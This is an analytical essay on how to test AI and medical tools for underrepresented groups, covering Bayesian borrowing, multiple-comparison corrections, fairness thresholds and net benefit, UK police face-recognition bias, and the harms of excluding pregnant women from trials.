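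Shrinkage is useful because small groups often produce extreme results by chance. *Use of Bayesian Hierarchical Models in the Presentation of Subgroup Analyses* (Rothmann, 2021) describes a trial of the diabetes drug liraglutide. Overall, patients on the drug had major heart events at 0.87 times the rate of patients on placebo. In Asia the figure was 0.62, with an interval from 0.37 to 1.04. A hierarchical model moved the Asian estimate toward the overall result, to 0.80, and narrowed the interval to 0.59–1.09. The new estimate seems more believable than a far larger benefit in one region.

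Another of Rothmann's examples is more troubling because shrinkage reversed the apparent result. A trial of the arthritis drug upadacitinib included only 26 Black patients. Of those who took upadacitinib, 33% improved, compared with 45% of those who took an older drug, methotrexate. After shrinkage, the estimated effect was a 6-point advantage for upadacitinib, because the estimate also drew on data from patients of other races, in whom upadacitinib did better. The interval ran from −32 to +43 points, so neither figure should have been given much weight.

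### When borrowing is justified

The FDA's draft guidance *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) explains when drug companies may reasonably borrow information between subgroups. The simplest hierarchical model is suitable if, before seeing the data, nobody has reason to expect the drug to work better in one subgroup than in another. It isn't suitable if, for example, a cancer drug attacks a molecule that only some patients' tumors have.

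A skin tool that works from photographs fails this condition because pigment changes the image. The draft suggests that a model can sometimes account for such a known factor directly and borrow only for the differences that remain. But estimating the effect of very dark skin requires cases in people with very dark skin, which the developer lacks.

The draft also describes ways to give borrowed data less weight. Suppose every sensitivity is treated as equally likely beforehand. In the group where the tool detected 19 of 20 cancers, there is then a 64% probability that its true sensitivity is above 90% without any borrowing. If the developer also counts each of the large group's 1,000 cancers as 6% of a case, this adds the equivalent of 57 detections in 60 cancers and raises the probability to 92%. That would meet the 90% level of certainty that the FDA has given as an example for follow-up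 drug studies, but three quarters of the evidence would come from people outside the group.

For this reason, the FDA wants companies to state how many patients the borrowed information is equivalent to. It also describes methods that borrow less when the group's results look different from the rest. *Small Area Bayesian Dynamic Borrowing* (2026) tested one such method in simulations of school test scores. A standard hierarchical model gave efficient but overconfident estimates. The new method's estimates were somewhat less precise, but its intervals contained the true value more often. Such methods offer limited protection to a very small group because its results will seldom look clearly different from everyone else's.

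The FDA used borrowing when it approved an intravenous form of the lupus drug belimumab for children. According to the FDA's *LEADER 3D*, a series of case studies on rare diseases, the company planned to enroll 100 children but found only 93. It had not expected even 100 to be enough for a conventional test. Of the children on belimumab, 52.8% responded, compared with 43.6% on placebo. The odds ratio was 1.5, with an interval from 0.6 to 3.5, so on their own the children's results were consistent with either benefit or harm.

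The company then combined these results with two adult trials, varying the weight on the adult data from 0 to 1. The probability that belimumab helped children reached 97.5% once the weight was at least 0.55. FDA reviewers thought this much weight was reasonable because the disease, drug levels in the blood and the measure of success were similar in adults and children.

AI developers could report results the same way, by publishing how much weight other groups' data must get for the tool to pass, rather than a single estimate. Outsiders could then judge whether the groups are similar enough to justify that weight. A weight of 0.55 would be hard to defend for a tool that analyzes photographs of skin when the group is people with type VI skin.

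Borrowing may also help less than people expect. Kawano and colleagues estimated the accuracy of Microsoft's phi-4 language model on 34 types of task, using about 27 questions per type. Using only each type's own questions gave a typical error of 8.2 points, and pooling alone barely improved on that. The error fell to 5.9 points when they added information about how difficult each question was for earlier models and which types of task were related. They point out that their method's assumptions matter most for the smallest groups.

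### Many groups at once

A developer who tests many groups will get some results due to chance. Suppose a tool works equally well for everyone, and the developer compares each of 20 groups with the rest of the population. If the comparisons are independent and use a 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, so the threshold for 20 groups is 0.25%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) applies it when comparing each group of patients with all the others. The correction reduces false alarms but also makes real failures harder to detect. If a gate blocks a tool only when a group's results are significantly worse, checking more groups with this correction makes it easier for a bad tool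 to pass.

If the gate instead requires proof that the tool works for each group, the danger is that a bad tool will pass by luck. With a Bonferroni correction for 20 groups, the zero-miss test needs 57 cancers per group instead of 29. The correction isn't always necessary. When release to each group depends only on that group's results, a 5% risk of wrongly passing the tool for that group may be acceptable, however many other groups the developer tests.

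The developer doesn't need a correction if it releases the tool only when it passes in every group, as under delayed deployment, because a bad result in any group blocks the release. But good tools will rarely be released. If a tool has an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 groups, its chance of passing in all of them is about 1%.

Repeated attempts cause a similar problem. A tool with a true sensitivity of 90% has a 4.7% chance of passing the zero-miss test. If a developer submits ten versions with this same sensitivity and tests each on 29 new cases, the chance that at least one passes is 38%. Since AI developers can produce new versions quickly, a gate should count failed attempts.

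Groups also overlap, and combining traits soon leaves very few people in some of them. Herlihy and colleagues took a sample of 5,000 diabetes patients, of whom 2,689 were women, 620 were women over 80, and 6 were Hispanic women over 80. Splitting the patients by age, sex and race or ethnicity produced 32 groups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 people.

Even a very large dataset may not have enough people from underrepresented groups. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity in clinical AI* (2026) used data on more than 250,000 critical-care admissions to find patients for whom two models gave conflicting predictions. Only a broad group of heart patients was large enough for a statistically clear result. For a smaller group, defined by age as well as heart disease, the estimated disagreement was high but too uncertain to act on.

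Herlihy and colleagues use regression to estimate performance in small groups more accurately. For example, their method estimates performance for Hispanic women over 80 partly from data on other Hispanic patients, other women and other people over 80. It also includes an adjustment for each exact combination of traits, which stays close to zero unless there is good evidence for it. They tested the method on a model that predicted which diabetes patients would soon return to the hospital. In groups of 25 or fewer, the method's estimates were much closer to the true values than separate calculations for each group. Its confidence intervals were up to 20% narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should.

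Narrowing an interval by 20% is a useful gain, equivalent to having about 56% more data, but a developer would still learn very little from six patients. The researchers also used the method to compare miss rates between groups and detected no differences. They concluded that the samples were too small to show whether the model worked equally well for everyone.

### Substitutes for real cases

The best way to get evidence about a small group is to oversample it, which means recruiting more of its members than a random sample would include. GSA did this for its face-matching study. Oversampling distorts the overall average, but the developer can correct this by weighting each group by its true share of users.

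Some developers use "oversampling" to mean copying the few examples they already have. This can help train a model, but it adds no evidence about how well the model works. Copying each case from the group of 20 cancers 50 times would turn 19 out of 20 into 950 out of 1,000, and the interval would shrink to 93.5% to 96.3% even though no new patients had been examined.

Synthetic cases have a subtler version of this problem. *Can You Rely on Your Model Evaluation?* (2023) tested whether artificial records could show how well a model works for small groups. In a dataset of adults, these records gave much more accurate estimates than the limited real test data and correctly identified the groups for whom the model did worst. But a generator has to learn what a group looks like from real examples. If it was trained on only a few melanomas on type VI skin, it may produce thousands of variations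 on those few. A tool that fails on realistic synthetic images probably has a problem, but success on them is weak evidence that it will detect real cancers.

A translated benchmark can have thousands of questions, so it avoids the shortage of cases and the random error in its score is tiny. But adding more translated questions doesn't make the benchmark more like everyday use. A few hundred questions from real users would reveal more, especially if they were randomly sampled.

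A developer can get a more precise estimate from a small sample of real conversations by adding cheap automated grades. In the method that Kawano and colleagues build on, a language model grades every conversation, people grade a random sample, and the developer corrects the automated average by the average error in that sample. Kawano and colleagues applied this to users' ratings of AI answers, while also sharing information between categories and using details such as the length of each answer. In the quarter of categories with the least precise estimates, the average interval shrank from 15 points to 7 on a 100-point scale. However, the automated predictions have to be reasonably good for the correction to help. In the phi-4 study, a simple version of the correction with poor predictions raised the typical error from 8.2 points to about 10.6.

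Finally, a developer may have a mechanistic reason to expect that a tool will work for a new group. For instance, skin tone can't change the input to a program that reads only blood test results, although the same results might indicate different risks in different groups. Such reasoning is usually more useful for predicting failure than for ruling it out. The false alarms on children's chest X-rays were predictable from anatomy, but failures can come from differences that nobody has thought of.

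Mechanistic evidence is most useful for deciding how much evidence to borrow from other groups, provided the developer commits to a figure before seeing the group's results. Without that commitment, a developer whose tool narrowly fails can look for the amount of borrowing that makes it pass, then find reasons why the groups are that similar. The belimumab analysis came after the children's trial, and the FDA now advises companies to plan such analyses in advance.

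## What level of performance should each group's results have to reach?

A system should normally have to do better for each group than what that group has now, counting both false alarms and missed cases. Many rules instead set a minimum level of performance or limit the gap between groups. Both are useful, but either can block a system that would help an underrepresented group, or allow one that would leave the group worse off.

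### Three thresholds applied to one tool

Write S(g) for a tool's sensitivity in group g, and C(g) for the sensitivity of the care that the group gets without the tool. The thresholds are then:

| Threshold | Group g passes if |
|---|---|
| Floor | S(g) ≥ f, where f is a fixed level such as 90% |
| Maximum gap | S(best-served group) − S(g) ≤ d, where d is a fixed number of points |
| Improvement | S(g) ≥ C(g) + m, where m is the smallest improvement worth having |

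Meta uses floors for its list of supported languages, and Microsoft's standard combines a maximum gap with any floor a team chooses. The FDA's 2026 order on skin-cancer software has a floor and an improvement test, but applies them only to patients overall.

Suppose a tool detects 94% of cases in group A and 82% in group B, while clinicians working alone detect 85% and 65%. The tool would fail a rule requiring at least 90% detection in each group. It would also fail a rule limiting the gap between groups to 5 points, because its gap is 12. Yet it raises detection by 9 points in group A and 17 in group B. For every 1,000 people in group B who have the disease, withholding the tool means missing 350 cases instead of 180.

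Suppose the tool detects 94% of cases in group A and 91% in group B, but clinicians already detect 95% in group B. This could happen if group B were children who go to a specialist hospital. The tool meets the floor, and the gap between groups is 3 percentage points. But if the tool replaced the clinicians, it would miss 90 cases per 1,000 in group B, up from 50.

Another problem with a gap limit is that a developer can meet it by making the tool worse for group A. Cutting group A's detection rate from 94% to 87% would bring the first tool within the 5-point limit without helping anyone in group B, a result that philosophers criticize as "levelling down".

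The improvement test has weaknesses too. If clinicians find only 65% of cases in group B because the health service has neglected its members, a tool that finds 66% could pass, and the neglect would continue. The test can also use a poor comparison, such as the outdated treatment in the sintilimab trial. Developers should therefore compare a tool with the best care that the group could realistically get, which may be better than the care the group gets today.

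A floor makes most sense where people would rely on a tool's all-clear instead of seeing a doctor, because they need to know how far to trust the result even if the alternative is poor. A large gap is a good reason to require the developer to find the cause and fix it by a deadline, but a weaker reason to withhold a tool that already helps the group. All three thresholds apply to a tool's true performance, so showing that the tool meets them requires enough cases from the group.

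### Counting false alarms

So far the example has covered only missed cases. A tool that flags everybody has a sensitivity of 100% in every group, so it would pass any floor or gap limit on sensitivity despite being useless. Separate limits on sensitivity and specificity would rule out such a tool, but they don't show whether finding more cases is worth the extra false alarms.

Net benefit, a measure that Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin popularized in 2006, puts both errors on one scale:

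net benefit = (true positives − w × false positives) / n

Here n is the number of people tested, and w is the harm of one false alarm as a fraction of the benefit of finding one case. Doctors can work out w from the lowest risk at which they would refer a patient. If that risk is 5%, they accept 19 false alarms for each cancer found, so w is 1/19.

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 people in group B have the disease, and that specificity is 80% for clinicians and 60% for the tool. As before, clinicians detect 65% of cases and the tool detects 82%. The table gives net benefit per 1,000 people, in units of cases found.

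| | Cases found | False alarms | Net benefit if one case is worth 19 false alarms | Net benefit if one case is worth 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 65 | 180 | 55.5 | 45 |
| Tool | 82 | 360 | 63.1 | 42 |
| Refer everybody | 100 | 900 | 52.6 | 0 |

The tool finds 17 more cases than the clinicians and raises 180 more false alarms, or about 11 for each extra case. It is better than the clinicians only if finding one more case is worth more than avoiding those 11 false alarms. For a deadly cancer that surgeons can cure when they catch it early, most people would probably accept the false alarms if each led to an unnecessary appointment, but they might not if each led to an unnecessary operation.

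Developers should calculate net benefit separately for each group, because a single total would let a small gain for a large majority cancel out a serious loss for a small group. They should also publish the results for several values of w, because patients and health services will disagree about which value is right.

Net benefit also depends on how common the disease is. If only 10 of the 1,000 people in group B had it, the same tool would raise about 116 extra false alarms for each extra case found. So a tool can be worth using in one group and not in another, even if its sensitivity and specificity are the same in both.

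### Why a gate can't demand every kind of equality

Differences in how common a disease is also limit what a gate can ask for. Suppose a test has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity in both groups, but 20% of people in group A have the disease and only 2% in group B. Per 1,000 people, the results are:

| | With the disease | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flagged people who have the disease |
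|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 200 | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| Group B | 20 | 18 | 98 | 16% |

The error rates are equal, but the risk after a positive result differs greatly between the groups. Reporting a 69% risk to everyone the test flagged would be accurate for group A but far too high for group B. For a positive result to indicate a 69% risk in both groups at the same sensitivity, the test could flag only 8 of the 980 healthy people in group B, a false-positive rate of 0.8%, compared with 10% in group A.

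A developer could instead tell flagged people in group A that their risk of having the disease is 69%, and those in group B that theirs is 16%. The test would then be calibrated, meaning that the risk it reports matches the share of people given that risk who have the disease. But if doctors referred everyone with a risk above 20%, they would refer flagged people in group A and nobody in group B, missing every case in group B.

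Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved in 2016 that risk scores can't be both calibrated in each group and balanced in their errors, unless the groups have the condition equally often or the predictions are perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova proved a similar result for yes-or-no predictions at about the same time. Both papers followed a dispute about COMPAS, software that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica found that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk far more often than white ones. Its maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both groups. Both claims were accurate, but the software could not have met both standards while the groups' rearrest rates differed.

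A gate that required calibration, equal sensitivity and equal specificity would therefore reject every imperfect system for any condition that is more common in one group. Allowing small differences in these measures helps when the groups have similar rates of disease, but it would not solve the problem for melanoma, which is much rarer in people with dark skin.

Floors don't conflict in this way. A good enough tool can be calibrated in every group and detect at least 90% of cases in each, although the cutoff for a referral may have to differ between groups. For medical tools, it would be sensible to require calibration, so that doctors know what a result means for their patient, and to judge errors by net benefit rather than require equal error rates. The case for equal false-positive rates is stronger when a false positive makes an innocent person a suspect.

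### The US identity standard

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the fourth revision of its standard SP 800-63, sets both absolute and relative limits on errors by software that compares a selfie with an ID photo for online identity checks. The software may accept an impostor at most once in 10,000 comparisons (a false match) and reject the genuine person at most once in 100 (a false non-match). Its performance for any demographic group may also be no more than 25% worse than for the overall population. If it wrongly rejects 0.6% of genuine users overall, for example, it may wrongly reject no more than 0.75% in any group.

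Together, these rules imply that a product that only just meets the overall limits can have at most one false match in 8,000 and one false rejection in 80 for each group. The groups must include those defined by sex, age and skin tone, where these traits affect the results. Disability is not on the list, although a facial difference can affect face matching. NIST also requires periodic independent testing and publication of at least a summary of the results.

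NIST compares each group with the overall population. A large group can pass this test more easily than a comparison with the best-served group. Suppose half of a product's users face a false rejection rate of 0.6% and the other half 1.0%. The overall rate is 0.8%, and 1.0% is exactly 25% above it, so the product passes even though one half's error rate is two thirds higher than the other's. The test protects small groups more because their results barely affect the overall rate.

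Relative limits can also favor the worse of two products. Suppose one product wrongly rejects 0.9% of people overall and 1.1% of older people, which is 22% worse, so it passes. Another rejects 0.2% overall and 0.3% of older people, which is 50% worse, so it fails, even though it wrongly rejects far fewer older people. According to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, NIST looked in 2022 for a measure that would not make an algorithm with low errors for everyone look worse than a less accurate one.

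The leading candidate measure divided the worst group's error rate by the geometric mean (a type of average) across groups, so a score of 1 meant equal error rates. Nearly all the products scored between 1 and 2 for false non-matches, but for false matches they ranged from about 6 to over 300. The 2025 standard uses a different measure, and the software has improved since, but these results suggest that the 25% limit is much harder to meet for false matches. A provider can't fix the problem by setting a different threshold for each group, because NIST requires a single fixed one.

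The Security Industry Association (2020), which represents security companies, has argued that large ratios mislead readers when the underlying error rates are tiny. This objection is fair for a login that the user can retry, but less convincing when software makes millions of comparisons or when one false match can lead to an arrest.

### UK police and the matching threshold

British police forces have had to choose between smaller group differences and more leads. They search the Police National Database, which holds about 19 million custody photos, for faces that resemble a suspect's. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports about 25,000 searches a month. The search software, made by Cognitec, scores each possible match for similarity and returns only those above a threshold.

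The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports a test of this software with photos of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 custody photos, balanced by ethnicity and sex. The second column of the table gives the share of searches that found the right person when that person was in the database. The other columns give the share of searches that wrongly returned somebody when the person was not in it.

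| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

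At a setting of 0.80, the false-positive rate for Black people was more than 100 times the rate for white people. At 0.70 it was only about four times as high, but half of the searches for Black people returned the wrong person. A gate based on ratios would therefore favor 0.70, the setting that does far more harm. The gap in percentage points is a better guide here because it grows from 5 at 0.80 to 39 at 0.70.

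Raising the threshold to 0.90 eliminated false positives in this test but created a different disparity. The software then found the right person in 97.9% of searches for Asian people, 91.3% for white people and 86.9% for Black people. None of the five settings would meet NIST's 25% limit for both kinds of error, although that limit applies to identity checks, not police searches.

We can compare the middle settings by counting both kinds of error in 1,000 hypothetical searches, half of them for people in the database. Raising the setting from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose 8 correct identifications and prevent about 12 false positives. Raising it from 0.85 to 0.90 would lose about 27 more correct identifications and prevent only one more false positive. If all the searches were for Black women, going from 0.80 to 0.85 would lose 7 correct identifications and prevent more than 40 false positives.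 On these photos, 0.85 looks like a good compromise.

A false positive harms the person the software wrongly returns from the database, not the person in the suspect's photo, though the two are usually of the same ethnicity and sex. The laboratory estimated who would be wrongly returned if the demographics of the people searched for matched national arrest figures. Black women made up about 1% of those arrests but 9% of the wrong people at the top of the results at a threshold of 0.70.

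Police leaders acted on the problem and then reversed their decision, according to documents obtained by Wilding and Boffey and reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (Guardian, December 10, 2025, as dated by Inner Temple Library). The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates policy across forces, learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold. The share of searches that produced a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained about the loss of leads, and the council restored the lower threshold the next month. It acknowledged in its own documents that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias.

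The fall from 56% to 14% doesn't show how much useful information the police lost, because a lead can be wrong. In the laboratory test, the system still found the right person in over 90% of searches at the highest threshold. Grainy CCTV images probably score lower than the volunteers' good photos, though, so a high threshold may have removed many correct matches in practice. Some of the missing leads must also have been false. To justify either threshold, the police would need to know how many correct and false leads it produced, and they have published nothing that shows this.

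The Home Office and the council refused to tell the reporters which threshold is in use. But according to the Home Office summary, the software found the right person in over 99% of the test searches at the operational setting. In the laboratory's results, the software reaches that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where the group differences are large.

Home Office ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates data protection, found out more than a year later. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), its deputy commissioner called it "disappointing" that nobody had told the regulator sooner.

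A better algorithm would reduce the conflict between leads and fairness. The laboratory also tested software from Idemia and found no significant demographic variation, according to Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan*. Even a newer version of the existing Cognitec software might have helped. The police database runs version 5.5, although version 5.9 is available, and Cognitec told Biometric Update in *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* that its upgrades had greatly reduced bias.

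In December 2025 the Home Office expected the replacement to be in use during 2026. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, published on November 4, 2026, says forces can start using it in 2027. Police will therefore have used the old algorithm for more than two years after their leaders learned of the bias.

The same announcement promises a law requiring independent tests for bias by age, sex and race, and a watchdog that could ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. The announcement doesn't say how large a difference would fail the test. If the threshold were any statistically significant difference, a test with a small enough sample would pass almost any system.

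At least one police force, Essex Police, paused its live facial recognition, which scans passers-by for wanted people, after a study found that the cameras were significantly more likely to identify Black people (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). The ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) confirms the pause.

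### Stakes, reversibility and human checks

The right threshold depends on how easily an error can be corrected. Someone wrongly rejected by Login.gov can take another selfie or prove their identity in person, so a modest improvement on the existing service may be enough for release, provided that those alternatives work for the group. A missed melanoma or a wrongful arrest is much harder to put right, so the gate should also set a strict limit on such errors in every group, which the developer should have to meet before release.

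Some errors also make later ones more likely. Liberty Investigates' *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man* reports that police arrested a man named Choudhury for a burglary 100 miles away, although he offered evidence that he had been at work meetings in Southampton that day. Police had his photo only because they had wrongly arrested him in 2021. They have now taken another, and he fears it will lead to more false matches.

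Stakes can vary within a single use. Police might reasonably accept more false leads when searching for a kidnapper than for a shoplifter, as long as officers check each lead properly. Under the net benefit formula, the threshold would be lower for serious crimes than for minor offenses because a correct match is worth more in a serious case.

The Home Office's main defense of the current system is that trained people review every match. Human review reduces harm, but it doesn't necessarily make the harm more equal. If reviewers caught 90% of false positives in every group, false positive rates at a threshold of 0.80 would fall from 9.9% to about 1% for Black women and from 0.1% to 0.01% for white women, but the ratio between the groups would stay the same. Reviewers may also do worse with some groups, since people tend to find it harder to tell apart faces of another race.

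In November 2026 the police inspectorate reported on how the check works in practice. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), some investigators "didn't know that RFR [retrospective facial recognition] results were intelligence rather than evidence". Some acted on potential matches without enough further inquiry, and in a few cases officers relied too heavily on the software.

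American police have made similar mistakes. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counts at least nine documented wrongful arrests linked to face recognition by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In one case, police arrested Christopher Gatlin based on a grainy photo of a partly hidden face, without corroborating evidence.

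A developer should therefore get credit for a human check only to the extent that tests show it works. The tests should measure, separately for each group, the errors that remain after people review the system's output under ordinary working conditions. NIST partly meets this standard by requiring identity providers to test the staff who compare faces and to retest them every year.

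## Which does more harm, leaving a group out or including it on weak evidence?

Either can do more harm, depending mostly on how good the group's existing care is and how quickly someone would notice the new product failing. Leaving a group out of testing is harder to justify than withholding a product from it, because people in the group may then use the product without evidence of how well it works for them, or avoid one that would have helped. The clearest examples of this come from pregnancy. There is less evidence about the harm done by AI systems released too early, because researchers have measured large differences in error rates between groups but have rarely followed up the people affected.

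### Pregnant women and the first COVID-19 vaccines

Pregnant women are more likely than other women of similar age to become severely ill with COVID-19, but the companies that developed the first vaccines left them out of the main trials. The FDA authorized the vaccines in December 2020 without advising against their use in pregnancy. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) did not recommend them for pregnant women until August 2021.

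Many pregnant women were not vaccinated against COVID-19. *SARS-CoV-2 infection and COVID-19 vaccination rates in pregnant women in Scotland* (Stock, Carruthers and colleagues, 2022) used national health records to follow almost every pregnancy in the country. Of the women who gave birth in October 2021, 32.3% had received two doses, compared with 77.4% of all women aged 18 to 44.

From December 2020 to October 2021, 104 infections in pregnancy led to critical care, and 102 of those were in unvaccinated women. These counts overstate the vaccines' benefit, because few pregnant women could get vaccinated in the early months. A fairer comparison is the rate of critical care per infection, which was 2.7% in unvaccinated women and 0.2% (1 of 550) in fully vaccinated women, although the two groups may have differed in other ways.

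The researchers also looked at 620 babies born within 28 days of their mother's infection. Of these, 14 were stillborn or died within four weeks, a rate of 22.6 per 1,000, against 5.6 per 1,000 for all births during the pandemic. All 14 mothers were unvaccinated when they caught the virus, but the researchers lacked the clinical records to tell whether COVID-19 had contributed to the deaths. Among women vaccinated during pregnancy, the rate was 4.3 per 1,000, no higher than usual.

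In *Sins of Omission*, Bilinski, Emanuel and Ciaranello (2025) used a model to estimate the harm done in the US by leaving pregnant women out of COVID-19 vaccine trials. They assumed that a reassuring trial would have raised vaccination among pregnant women to the level of other women of the same age in the same state. If so, a trial would have prevented 71 maternal deaths and 139 stillbirths between March and November 2021, about a fifth of those linked to COVID-19.

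The link between those deaths and the exclusion was modelled, not observed. The model assumes that the missing trial caused the whole gap in vaccination, but misinformation also discouraged women. *Vaccination in pregnancy* (Kennedy, MacDonald and Costa Clemens, 2025) describes false claims on social media that the vaccines caused infertility and miscarriage. However, pregnant women had been more likely than the comparison group to get a flu vaccine in 2019, so they were not generally more reluctant to get vaccinated. The exact numbers are doubtful, but the missing evidence very probably led to some deaths.

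### A false alarm about an HIV drug

A group can also lose access to a good product because of weak evidence of harm. In 2016 Botswana became one of the first countries to offer the HIV drug dolutegravir to all adults, including women who might become pregnant. Researchers there later found neural tube defects (serious defects of the brain or spine) in four of 426 infants exposed to the drug. That rate, 0.94%, was about ten times the usual one. In 2018 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised caution, and many countries refused to offer dolutegravir to women of childbearing age. Larger studies found no increased risk, and WHO reversed its advice in 2019.

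The alarm was reasonable, because at the usual rate of about one case per 1,000 infants, a sample of 426 would include four or more cases by chance only about 0.1% of the time. But researchers monitor many drugs for many kinds of birth defect, so they will occasionally get a false alarm this strong.

Bilinski and colleagues estimate how many women died because they did not get the drug. About 14 million women of childbearing age were taking HIV treatment. The share of them on dolutegravir was 26.2 percentage points lower than the trend among men suggested it should have been, and the drug prevented about 0.88 deaths per 1,000 women compared with the older treatment:

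14,000,000 × 0.262 × 0.00088 ≈ 3,228 deaths

This is also an inference, because it extends the pattern in one survey to the whole world. The researchers argue that a trial could have prevented these deaths, but it would have had to be large. By their figures, a trial with 200 women in each arm would have had less than a 1% chance of detecting a rise in defects to 1%, compared with an 83% chance for a trial with 1,000 in each arm.

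### Moving the risk into ordinary care

Doctors in Europe prescribed thalidomide for morning sickness from 1956 to 1962, although it had not been tested in trials with pregnant women. It harmed about 8,000 infants, of whom 3,000 died shortly after birth. People often cite thalidomide as the reason to keep pregnant women out of trials, but Bilinski and colleagues calculate that a trial in which 200 pregnant women took the drug would have harmed about 33 infants and prevented nearly all the other cases. Researchers would probably have stopped such a trial early, so the number harmed might have been lower.

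The same is true of drugs today. *Urgent Action Needed from NIH, FDA, Congress, and HHS to Improve Inclusion* (Lowry, 2024) summarizes a report by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which found that 70% of pregnant women take at least one prescription drug. The chair of the committee behind the report said many of them are in effect taking part in "a large and uncontrolled safety experiment". Companies commonly exclude pregnant women from trials for fear of lawsuits. Yet the committee found no liability claims from pregnant women's participation in trials since 1962, and many from women who had taken drugs already on the market.

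Women also respond to missing evidence by giving up treatment. *How Machine Learning Can Help Close Evidence Gaps for Drug Safety* cites an online survey of more than 1,200 women. Of those who stopped a medicine, lowered the dose or missed one during pregnancy, 36.5% did so without consulting a health professional.

Doctors can also be overcautious about giving a treatment to a group, even when a trial has included that group. *Call for a unified approach to Monkeypox infection in pregnancy* reports that UK doctors used corticosteroids for severe COVID-19 less often in pregnant patients than in others, although RECOVERY, a large UK trial of COVID-19 treatments, admitted pregnant women.

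For most AI systems, the case for testing on every group is stronger still, because a developer can usually test software on stored images or recordings without anyone acting on the results. The main drawbacks are the expense and some loss of privacy. The harder decision is whether to release the system to a group while the results for that group are still uncertain.

### AI systems released too early

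British police have searched custody photos with face recognition since 2013. Wilding and Boffey report that after an upgrade in 2021, Home Office tests showed a sevenfold increase in correct matches, but also more false positives for women than for men and differences between racial groups. The Home Office commissioned independent testing in the winter of 2023, about ten years after the system's launch. In that testing, false positives were far more common for Black people than for white people.

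These tests measured the software's errors, and the harm to people is mostly inferred. Police made more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, and Wilding and Boffey conclude from this that thousands of people could have been misidentified. As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests resulting from these searches, but it was not known how many people officers had questioned by mistake. A false match can lead to a wrongful arrest, as it did for Choudhury. Bot Mutiny reports that inspectors found some users had uploaded blurred photos or photos with several faces, so error rates in practice may differ from those in the laboratory.

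One medical example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes how Obermeyer and colleagues audited it with data on 49,618 patients, 6,079 of them Black. The algorithm used past spending to estimate how ill people were. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

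The audit measured who missed out on selection, but not how many of them became sicker as a result. The disparity arose because the developer chose the wrong thing to predict, spending, and not because there was too little data on Black patients. A gate that checked how well the algorithm predicted each group's spending might therefore have let it through.

Some measured gaps are much smaller. *Evaluating precision medicine tools in cystic fibrosis for racial and ethnic fairness* reports on a model that predicts flare-ups of lung disease. For predictions three months ahead, its sensitivity was 59.6% for Black patients and 62.7% for white patients, and its specificity was 60.8% and 64.1%. The difference appears to be real, but it doesn't show that using the model would harm Black patients, which depends on whether their doctors would predict flare-ups better without it.

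Doctors can easily overlook even a serious fault in an AI system. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, which makes it hard to judge how often a system is wrong. A failure confined to a group they rarely treat would be even harder to notice.

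*Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models* notes that medical AI lacks systematic evaluation after release. The small number of documented injuries is therefore weak evidence that injuries are rare. Without such evaluation, it is also impossible to compare the total harm from early release with the total harm from exclusion. A developer can still compare the expected results of early release and exclusion for a particular tool.

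### A worked example

Suppose 1,000 people in an underrepresented group develop a certain cancer each year, and clinicians find 700 of the cases. A new tool would replace the clinicians' judgment. Based on the evidence so far, the developer thinks the tool has a 60% chance of finding 900 cases a year and a 40% chance of finding only 500.

If a health service uses the tool without knowing which is true, the expected number of cases found each year is

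0.6 × 900 + 0.4 × 500 = 740

Once the service knows, it can keep a good tool and go back to clinicians if the tool is bad. The expected number then rises to

0.6 × 900 + 0.4 × 700 = 820

Over two years, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Found in year 1 | Found in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the tool | 700 | 700 | 1,400 |
| Release without monitoring | 740 | 740 | 1,480 |
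| Study for a year, then decide | 700 | 820 | 1,520 |
| Release with monitoring that settles the matter in a year | 740 | 820 | 1,560 |

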